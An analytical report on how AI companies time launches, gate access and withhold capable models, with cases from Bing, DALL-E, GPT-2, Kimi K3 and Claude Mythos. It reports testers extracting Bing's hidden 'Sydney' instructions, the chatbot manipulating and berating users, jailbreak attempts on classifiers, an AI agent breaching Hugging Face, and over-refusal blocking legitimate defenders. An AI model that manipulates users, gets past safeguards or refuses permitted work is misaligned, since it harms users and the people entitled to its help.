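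Altman's view of the threat changed quickly. On the day of the release, he told CNBC that Gemini 3 had had "less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared", according to Keegan's *Altman*. He expected to end the code red by January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). He had reason to sound calm, since he was on air with the head of Disney to discuss its $1 billion investment in OpenAI, but the early figures support him. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by less than 3% in November, to 5.84 billion, while visits to Gemini's rose by 14%, to 1.35 billion.

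Those figures did not predict the following months well. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT lost much of its share of American prompts, mostly to Gemini. Nobody can say how much more ChatGPT would have lost without the code red, or how much of Gemini's growth came from Gemini 3. But a company can evidently learn little about the damage from the first few weeks after a rival's launch.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Altman treats a new rival like a pandemic that must be fought before it spreads: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." OpenAI had already declared code reds over the Chinese company DeepSeek and over Claude. Each code red postpones other work, so a company that declares them often may keep delaying the products that were supposed to pay for its models.

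### Launching the day before a rival's event

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. Google's annual developer conference opened the next day, a date Google had published in March. In February, OpenAI had also previewed Sora within hours of Google announcing Gemini 1.5. This timing, twice in three months, seems unlikely to be chance.

Announcing a product just before a rival does works better than announcing it just after, because the audience then compares the rival's product with one it has already seen. When Google demonstrated Project Astra, a prototype assistant that talks about what a phone's camera is pointed at, reporters had watched OpenAI's GPT-4o do much the same a day earlier.

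A company that times a launch to a rival's event may announce a product before it is ready. OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode on stage and promised it to paying users within weeks. In June it postponed the feature, at the end of July it gave access to a small group, and most subscribers got it only in late September. The launch date also left little time for safety testing. A large gap between what a company shows on stage and what customers can use that day can therefore be a sign that it tied its launch too closely to a rival's event.

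### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), compares two Chinese launches that drew very different responses.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of a leading American model | $60 (OpenAI's o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
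| Largest falls in share price | Nvidia, 17% | The Chinese AI companies Zhipu, 35%, and MiniMax, 17% |

DeepSeek's R1 model was close to the best on reasoning tests, its weights were free to download, and its price was a small fraction of its competitors'. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed. On 27 January OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model for free users. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so R1 may not have brought the launch forward. A chief executive's public statement that a rival has changed the schedule therefore doesn't show that any particular date moved.

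OpenAI charged programmers $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, still twice DeepSeek's price. It could not have driven R1 off the market by charging less, because R1's weights are public and anyone with suitable chips can run it. The price of R1 therefore depends on the cost of renting chips, whatever DeepSeek does. American companies responded more slowly to the open weights. OpenAI published its own open weights, gpt-oss, in August 2025, more than six months after R1.

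OpenAI and its American rivals responded slowly, but this did them less harm than investors had expected chipmakers to suffer. On OpenRouter, the share of tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. But total traffic grew about a hundredfold, so those companies' traffic still grew nearly fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue almost doubled between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

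Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, but its price was close to those of the leading models. Running the full index cost 29% less with K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 produced its answers at about half the speed. The largest reported share price falls were at other Chinese developers, which sold similar models and had few other products. Taboga warns that other news, including renewed war between the United States and Iran, also moved share prices that week, so the falls do not measure the effect of K3 alone.

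K3 competed on ability, so the natural response was a better model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3, and it topped the same index. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient model. Some commentators suspected that American companies hold back finished models to release when a rival launches one. Taboga notes that the sequence of releases fits this idea but that no public evidence confirms it.

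Eight days is too short to train and test a model, so Anthropic must have had Opus 5 nearly ready. That doesn't mean it was holding the model back, because the leading companies release so often that a launch soon after a rival's may be a coincidence. Companies also have a reason not to keep models in reserve, since a model loses about half its potential share in ten weeks and may only match the product it was meant to beat by the time it is released.

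### Cheaper models on the same day

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic claimed Opus 5.5 matched the performance of its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. OpenAI set its prices 50% below its existing promotional rate for GPT-5.6. Both companies' chief executives had called for slower development at the frontier that month, but the new models offered lower prices without a major gain in ability.

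Neither company could have built its models in response to the other's. Both releases were probably already planned, since OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper versions and Anthropic presented Opus 5.5 as the first of a family that would arrive over the following weeks. But a company that hears of a rival's launch in the morning can publish a finished announcement or lower its price by the afternoon. No one has reported whether either company did so.

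Cutting prices in response to a rival's launch can sharply reduce profit. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens that cost it $4 to produce. If it halves the price to $5, its profit on each million falls from $6 to $1, and it must sell six times as much to earn the same total profit. If better software has also halved its cost to $2, its profit is $3 and it needs to sell only twice as much. Both companies said that greater efficiency paid for their price cuts, but outsiders can't check this without seeing their costs.

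Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the two are in a price war that makes it harder for them to profit from their models. Farrell and Saloner showed that a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently, but only where each new user makes a product more valuable to the next. Programmers who choose a model because it is cheap can switch as soon as another is cheaper. A price cut has failed if profit per sale falls faster than sales rise, or if customers leave when the old price returns.

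### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, a run that included Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm also found that Neon matched Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

A company that releases this often hardly needs to plan a response, because it will have a new model ready within weeks of any rival's launch. Google could not have prepared four models after seeing what Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September, so the run must already have been under way. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave an explanation unrelated to rivals, calling AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

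Frequent releases can hurt the company that makes them. Business customers have to test each version on their own work, and some will skip versions or stay with an old one. Every model also needs chips, which Google was short of in July. If a company released more than it could serve, customers would see lower limits and missing features soon after a launch. Google's removal of the stronger models from free accounts on 9 October, which it did not explain, is consistent with this.

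### Doing nothing

A company often loses less by ignoring a rival's launch than it might seem. At the leading developers' usual pace, a company that keeps to its schedule has on average only about five weeks until its next release. The rival may also run into trouble without any response from competitors. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A competitor that had cut its prices that week would have given up income to keep customers who could not have subscribed to Moonshot's service anyway.

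A company that waits to respond to a rival's launch may realize too late that waiting was a mistake. Existing customers tend to stay for a while out of habit, and in a fast-growing market total use can keep rising while new customers go elsewhere. In July 2026, American developers' closed models processed more tokens on OpenRouter than ever before, but their share was barely a third of what it had been 18 months earlier. The company should therefore watch which product new customers choose first, because they haven't yet formed a habit.

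## Choosing who gets access first and how fast to admit the rest

OpenAI introduced Dots, its personal agents, on 29 September 2026 to compete with Meta's assistant Muse (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). At first, individual users needed the $100-a-month Pro plan. In November OpenAI began testing Dots on its $20 Plus plan (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*), and on 2 December it opened them to all Plus subscribers. It also admitted people in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for the first time.

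### Five reasons for a gate

A gate is any rule that keeps some people out for a while, and it can serve five purposes. The purpose is usually clear from whom the company admits first and what changes just before it admits everyone else.

| Reason for the gate | Who gets in first | What changes before it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computing capacity | Paying customers, often with a cap on use | The company gets more chips or a cheaper model |
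| Finding faults | A varied group whose complaints the company invites | The company fixes what they found |
| Limiting harm | People the company knows or has vetted | The company adds filters or monitoring |
| Creating demand through scarcity | Enthusiasts, often with invitations to pass on | Nothing technical |
| Legal limits by region | Everyone in some countries | A regulator is satisfied, or the company alters the product for that region |

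Limited computing capacity explains much of why OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro subscribers. An agent that browses and shops uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said in early November that a wide release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by its own measure does demanding everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. A Plus subscriber pays a fifth of the Pro price, so even one who used Dots as heavily as a Pro subscriber would now cost OpenAI less per dollar of subscription than a Pro subscriber did before. OpenAI also told reporters that it had used the Pro subscribers to make Dots more reliable, so the limited release also helped it find faults.

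Finding faults and limiting harm both call for a small group of users, but each calls for different people. A company looking for faults wants strangers who will do things its engineers never thought of, while a company worried about harm wants people it trusts not to do that.

Legal limits are the easiest to spot because users can't get past them by paying more. Forlini gives no reason for the delay in Europe. Language can't explain it, because Britain waited too. The countries that waited have similar data-protection laws, so a legal check is the most likely explanation. Google also left out the EU when it widened access to Bard in May 2023, then added it in July after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions.

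A company's own explanation is weaker evidence than these signs. Caution is a more flattering reason for limiting access than a shortage of chips, and a company is unlikely to admit that it turned people away to seem popular.

### When it pays to turn customers away

Sellers sometimes profit from turning customers away. *Buying Frenzies and Seller-Induced Excess Demand* (DeGraba, 1995) explains how this happens with products that buyers can't yet judge.

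Suppose 100 people are considering a new gadget. Half will find it worth $100 and half only $20, but nobody will know which half they are in until they have read the reviews and seen a friend's gadget. Until then, each would pay up to the average, $60. Once people know what the gadget is worth to them, the seller offers any leftover stock at $20.

If the seller makes 100 gadgets, one for each customer, people can safely wait. Waiting gives each of them an even chance of getting something worth $100 for $20, an expected gain of $40, so nobody will pay more than $20 in advance, and the seller takes in $2,000. If the seller makes only 90, anyone who waits while the others buy will find none left. Customers expect this, so they all try to buy at once, even at a price just under $60. Ten of them get nothing, but the seller takes in nearly $5,400, more than the $5,000 it could earn by making 50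 and selling them later at $100 to the people who turned out to like them.

The argument works for concert tickets, but Courty and Nasiry (2013), in *Product Launches and Buying Frenzies*, object that it fails when a company keeps producing, because the ten people who missed out know that more gadgets are coming. They modelled a launch followed by a period of ordinary sales. Scarcity can still be profitable if buyers are unsure enough about the product and somewhat, but not extremely, impatient. The launch price must be low enough that buyers don't all wait for a clearance. Once most of them are buying, there will be no clearance, so each is better off buying early.

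Courty and Nasiry also list explanations that don't depend on price. A company may keep a product scarce to suggest high quality, or to collect favourable reviews from enthusiasts before anyone else tries it. People may also pay more for a scarce product if they think it is scarce because it is popular. There has been little empirical work on any of this. The findings of the main study, which looked at the car market, did not fit DeGraba's model, although Courty and Nasiry argue that they fit their own.

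Most of this theory has little bearing on chatbots, whose users rarely commit to a purchase. Scarcity can still bring a chatbot company attention and good first reviews. Gmail gained a lot of attention this way.

### Gmail's invitations

Google announced Gmail on 1 April 2004, offering a gigabyte of free storage, about 500 times as much as Microsoft's Hotmail. Time's *How Gmail Happened* reports that the team couldn't get the computers it needed for a proper launch because colleagues doubted Gmail would launch. Gmail ended up running on 300 old machines that nobody else at Google wanted. Google gave accounts to a thousand outsiders, who could each invite a couple of friends. In *A 20-year email revolution that began on April Fool's Day* (Liedtke, 2024), Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, says there was room for only 10,000 users.

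Invitations soon sold on eBay for $150, and at one point for $250. Georges Harik, who was responsible for most of Google's new products, told Time that people hailed the limited release as one of the best marketing decisions in the industry's history, "but it was a little bit unintentional". Google had limited access because it lacked the capacity for more users.

Gmail's invitation system also had drawbacks, which popular accounts tend to leave out. Buchheit thought Gmail could have grown a lot more in its first year with more resources. Brian Rakowski, its first product manager, went to dinner parties where people criticised a service they had not been able to try. Many disliked the idea that Google would scan their messages to choose advertisements, and few of them could see how small those advertisements were. Rivals also had time to respond, and Yahoo raised its free storage from 4 megabytes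 to 100 in June 2004, while most people still needed an invitation to join Gmail.

Google kept giving Gmail users more invitations to hand out, and on 14 February 2007 it stopped requiring an invitation to join. The requirement did Gmail little lasting damage because Gmail, unlike Google+, was useful to people whose friends hadn't joined. A chatbot is also useful to people whose friends don't use it.

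### Bing's waitlist and "Sydney"

Microsoft unveiled a new version of Bing on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, and at first offered it only as a limited preview for desktop computers. More than a million people joined the waitlist within 48 hours, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet*. A week later, the waitlist had several million people.

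The Express Tribune's *How to get Microsoft's new AI-enhanced Bing* (2023) explained that people could move up the queue by setting Microsoft's products as the defaults on their PC and installing the Bing app on their phone. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, wrote in a message reprinted by BetaNews that the company gave these people priority "to optimize the initial experience". This made some technical sense, because Microsoft had yet to bring the chatbot to other browsers, but a person's default search engine doesn't affect how well a chatbot runs. Thurrott's *Oh, Bing* objected that the settings exist to increase the use of Microsoft's online services and show people its advertisements. Microsoft was offering earlier access in return for defaults, for which Google was paying billions of dollars a year.

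Some testers soon got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which included its code name, Sydney. In long conversations, its replies could turn hostile or strangely intimate. It insisted to one user that it was still 2022 and told him to apologise for disagreeing. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot wrote that it was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

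Microsoft had already described the problem in milder terms in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing. In sessions of 15 or more questions, it wrote, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to copy the tone of the person typing. Both faults arise because a language model's input is the whole conversation so far. That includes its own earlier replies, so one strange reply makes another more likely. Microsoft added that most people wouldn't run into the problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

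On 17 February, the day after Roose's column, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The following week, Microsoft said that it would not typically find long, intricate conversations in internal testing, and that it had opened the preview to find such cases.

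This defence is only partly convincing. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020, and in November 2022 a user complained on a Microsoft forum that it was misbehaving. That version ran on earlier models, but the complaint was a good reason to test long conversations before the February launch. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing OpenAI's newest model into Bing. Microsoft was in a hurry and launched the new Bing the day after Google announced Bard.

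Restricting access limited how many people had such conversations, and Microsoft could change the chatbot for all of them overnight. But the testers included journalists, so a reply that one person saw on 14 February was international news two days later.

Microsoft then widened access in small steps. On 22 February, less than a week after its major fixes, it added the chatbot to its phone apps but kept the waitlist (Fortune, 2023). It raised the limit to six exchanges per conversation and added a counter and a choice of tones, according to its release notes. In March, Microsoft raised the limits to ten exchanges per conversation and 120 a day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*. Okemwa (2023) found in *Try your luck and sign up for the new Bing* that Microsoft seemed to be admitting new applicants immediately by the middle of March.

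Microsoft officially ended the waitlist for Bing's chatbot on 4 May 2023, six days before Google ended Bard's. Microsoft (2023) reported more than half a billion chats in the first 90 days.

### How many testers it takes to find a rare fault

The size of a preview limits which faults testers are likely to find. Suppose 10,000 testers have 20 conversations each, or 200,000 in all. A fault that appears on average once in 50,000 conversations should appear about four times, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^200,000, or about 98%. For a fault that appears once in a million conversations, the same calculation gives only an 18% chance.

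| Testers | Conversations | Chance of seeing a 1-in-50,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-a-million fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 98% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 150,000 | 3,000,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

A one-in-a-million fault sounds negligible, but half a billion chats in 90 days is about 5.6 million a day. At that rate the fault would appear five or six times every day, and the whole 200,000-conversation test would amount to 52 minutes of ordinary use. (If Microsoft counted every exchange as a chat, the test would be equivalent to several hours.)

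The percentages also overstate the chance of catching a fault, because a tester has to notice and report it after it appears. If testers report one case in ten, a test of 200,000 conversations is only as good as one of 20,000, and the 98% falls to 33%. Testers may also use the product differently from the public. If a fault with an overall rate of one in 50,000 occurs only in very long conversations, and these are 1% of the total, it appears in one long conversation in 500. A few thousand long conversations would almost certainly reveal it, but a million short ones would not. People who enjoy breaking chatbots also share their methods, so a fault that was rare in testing may become common within a day of the public launch.

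The same arithmetic suggests how fast to widen access. If a fault never appears in a test, the company can be 95% confident that its rate is below three divided by the number of conversations. After 200,000 conversations without a case, the fault could still occur as often as once in 67,000. If users keep having 20 conversations a week and the company goes straight from 10,000 testers to 10 million users, they will have 200 million conversations in the first week, and the fault could appear up to 3,000 times. If the company goes to 100,000 users instead, the limit is about 30 cases. Each further week without a case allows another tenfold increase with the same limit, so the company could reach 10 million users two weeks later than if it had opened all at once.

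Thirty rude replies are tolerable, but thirty pieces of dangerous medical advice may not be, so a company should admit people in smaller steps where a single reply could do serious harm. The schedule also depends on someone checking the conversations each week, because admitting people gradually without reviewing the results only delays the launch.

### Gates that opened as rivals arrived

OpenAI offered GPT-3, a large language model, to programmers in June 2020 through a private beta with a waitlist, and reviewed the apps they built before the public could use them. By the summer of 2021, programmers on the waitlist had alternatives. The volunteer group EleutherAI published the weights of GPT-J, a much smaller model, in June, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened a model of about GPT-3's size to anyone who signed up in August. OpenAI dropped its waitlist for programmers in supported countries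 in November 2021 and credited progress on safety. AI21's model may have mattered too, but three months would be a slow response when rivals often respond to each other within weeks.

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then added about 1,000 people a week. On 20 July, OpenAI promised in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) to invite a million people from the waitlist over the coming weeks, which would have taken about 19 years at the earlier pace. It had first blocked uploads of realistic faces and made its content filters more accurate. It also began to charge for extra images, so heavy users would help pay for the computing.

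Rivals were opening up their own image generators in the same weeks. Midjourney opened its generator to everyone in mid-July, according to VentureBeat. On 22 August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download and run, according to *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022). OpenAI dropped its waitlist for DALL-E on 28 September. By then more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over 2 million images a day.

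OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributed the change to better safety systems, but dated the improvements no more precisely than "the past months". The July invitations show that OpenAI had started widening access before Stable Diffusion was publicly released, so Stable Diffusion could only have sped up the last step. It probably did, because a waitlist no longer prevents misuse once people can download a similar tool, and people still waiting had good reason to try a competitor. A Washington Post report republished by Automation Alley notes that Google and Meta had similar systems but said they weren't ready for the public, while the start-ups went ahead and released theirs.

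OpenAI admitted people to its search engine in a more orderly way, starting on 25 July 2024 with a prototype called SearchGPT. It gave access to about 10,000 users and some publishers, and opened a waitlist. Google had already put AI Overviews in front of every American searcher, so OpenAI was also announcing that it intended to compete. OpenAI's demonstration included the wrong dates for a music festival, but this was a minor embarrassment because few people could use the product and it had a separate name from ChatGPT. On 31 October, OpenAI added search to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and people on the SearchGPT waitlist. Free users with an account got it on 16 December, and people without one on 5 February 2025.

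This order combines two reasons to limit access. Ten thousand testers are enough to find common faults, and OpenAI's decision to serve paying customers about six weeks before free users suggests that cost mattered after testing. The whole process took six and a half months, even though Google and the start-up Perplexity already offered generated answers with links.

### Kimi K3 runs out of computing

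Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing) without a waitlist and had to improvise one. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reports that the company stopped selling new subscriptions on 19 July. According to TechNode (2026), requests in the first 48 hours far exceeded the company's projections and brought its computers close to their limit. PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* adds that Moonshot reserved all its capacity for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions in batches.

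Moonshot could also have raised its prices or slowed the service for everyone. By turning away new customers, it kept its promise to paying customers but lost potential ones when they were most interested. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 five days after the pause. Taboga treats the episode as proof that a strong model is only one part of a service, and that a company without enough chips can't sell its model to everyone who wants it.

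Publishing K3's weights gave Moonshot a partial way around its own limits on access. It released them on 27 July, as it had promised earlier that month (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The files take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, but a company with a data centre can run them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that Moonshot can thus benefit from other companies' computing power. K3 can then reach more people, though Moonshot gives up part of the income from serving them.

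### Signs that a gate is too tight, or opened too early

A company is admitting people too slowly when those still waiting can get something as good elsewhere. *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (Tsai, 2022), posted the day the waitlist ended, quotes a commenter who thought DALL-E had no equal at launch but had since "missed the boat". One comment proves little, but a company can look for the same problem by tracking the share of invited people who use their invitations. If that share falls from one month to the next, the waitlist overstates how many people still want access.

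Testers' reports also help a company decide when to admit more people. If several weeks pass without a new kind of fault, the company will learn little more from the same group, and only a larger or different one will find the rarer faults. High prices for invitations, like those for Gmail on eBay in 2004, show that many people want access, but not that the company could serve them. Google couldn't have served them that April, however strict its limits on access looked.

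The clearest sign that a company opened access too early is that it soon takes some of it back. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges ten days after launching the new Bing, and Moonshot closed subscriptions after three days. Unlike Microsoft, Moonshot misjudged demand. A waitlist would have let it admit only as many people as its computers could serve, so it wouldn't have had to stop suddenly.

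Microsoft limited access with a waitlist, but the testers it admitted found a fault within a week that Microsoft had missed. A fault that appears so quickly in a limited preview is common enough for a much smaller test to find, if someone holds long conversations in it. Admitting fewer people in February would have drawn less attention to Sydney, but Microsoft needed to run that kind of test before it admitted anyone.

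## Holding back a capable model when rivals may soon match it

A company that thinks a finished model is dangerous may keep it from the public for longer than a waitlist would. This protects people only until those who would misuse the model can get an equally capable one elsewhere. When OpenAI first withheld a model for this reason in 2019, two students published a rough equivalent six months later.

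### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continued whatever text a person gave it, often convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only the smallest of four versions and released the others over the rest of the year.

| Date in 2019 | Version OpenAI published | Parameters |
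|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| 20 August | Large | 774 million |
| 5 November | Full | 1.5 billion |

In May OpenAI also began giving the two largest versions to research partners, who studied how people might use them. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full version scored 6.91 and the large one 6.72, so publishing the full version after the large one seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a program that recognised the full version's text about 95% of the time, but thought the program too unreliable to use alone.

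OpenAI released the full version 264 days after announcing it and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It thought the gaps between releases had been useful for studying risks and hoped other developers would learn from the experience.

OpenAI's delay may have had little to do with the lack of misuse. On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model, the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding and trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For the last 75 days of the delay, anyone could download a similar model. If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, some sign of misuse would probably have appeared in that time, though 75 days is a short time to look for it.

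OpenAI also gave up very little by waiting, because it sold no products in 2019. Today, a company that holds back its best model loses sales to competitors.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the public. The company had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase. The partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

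On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, whose partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Checking, reporting and fixing those flaws had become the slow part of the work.

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic split its successor into two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both run on the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic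 said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5.

Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A launch of that size takes longer than a week to prepare, so Anthropic probably already expected to have such safeguards ready. Outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, had spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past them in general. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a brief test.

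The split reduced the business Anthropic loses by restricting the model. At the rate frontier models lose share on OpenRouter, a finished model held back for nine weeks would start with about 53% of the share it could have had. With Fable, Anthropic can sell the model's writing, coding and analysis to everyone while withholding only its most dangerous uses.

The restrictions hinder people with legitimate work in the blocked subjects. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. Customers complained about refusals, and in September Anthropic released version 5.1 of both models, which it said would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions. Some users would also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Since 6 October, security professionals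 have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with looser safeguards.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, describing it as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It went first to a select group of cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, were to get access once the company was satisfied that the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

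Argon's restricted release also had a commercial use as a pre-announcement. Three weeks earlier, TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* had described Gemini users growing impatient after Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagships. Google could now tell them that its own flagship was coming.

Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, again for Fairwind defenders only. Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after it had gathered feedback and improved its guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). On 10 November, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*; Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*).

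| Model | Announced | Public release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 13 |

OpenAI had more reason to wait than the other two, because it alone was publishing weights, which a company can't recall.

Google could not have kept Carbon's general abilities scarce. On the index Franzen cites, Carbon scored 59 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Thirteen days is also little time for a hospital or phone company to find and fix flaws in its software, though it may be enough to test guardrails. So Google's wish for feedback explains the short restriction better than the "critical head start" that Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers its partners.

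### Whom a restriction delays

Restricting access to a model can hold back defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares two groups that a company has shut out of a model. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack those options.

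Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 a year for defenders. A constant rate means that a group still looking has the same chance of success in any week, however long it has been looking. At 0.95 a year, the average wait is 1/0.95 years, or about 12.6 months. The probability that a group with rate λ has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

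| | Skilled attackers | Ordinary defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
| Chance of having a substitute after a year | 61% | 50% |
| What immediate release would add to that chance | 39 points | 50 points |

Restricting a model delays defenders more than attackers if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. In that case, if the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds more to what defenders can do. The opposite holds if defenders find substitutes faster. For example, if attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, release adds almost four times as much to attackers' chance of having such a model after a year as it does to defenders'.

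Even if attackers get substitutes for a restricted model faster than defenders do, that alone doesn't justify releasing it. Opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't bother to steal one, have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Attackers may also get more out of the same model than defenders do. Commey finds that release beats restriction once attackers get substitutes fast enough, but that with enough opportunistic misuse, release is never better, however fast they get them.

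Competition changes these rates. Suppose attackers' 0.95 consists of 0.50 from rivals releasing comparable models and 0.45 from theft, copying and their own research, while defenders' 0.70 consists of the same 0.50 and 0.20 from other sources. If rivals release such models three times as often, the rates become 1.95 and 1.70. After a year, 86% of attackers and 82% of defenders have a substitute, so the gap shrinks from 11 points to 4. A restriction therefore has less effect on both groups when rivals release faster, whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

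Safeguards can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. Commey notes that a single incident can't show how often this happens.

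### A three-month head start

In a defender-first window, a company gives a model to selected defenders, then releases it publicly on a fixed date. Defenders gain a head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

Take defenders who need three months on average, which is a rate of 4 a year. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, and the window lasts three months, or 0.25 years. With μ for the defenders' rate, λ for the attackers' and τ for the length of the window, Commey's formula for the chance that a defender is protected in time is

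μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

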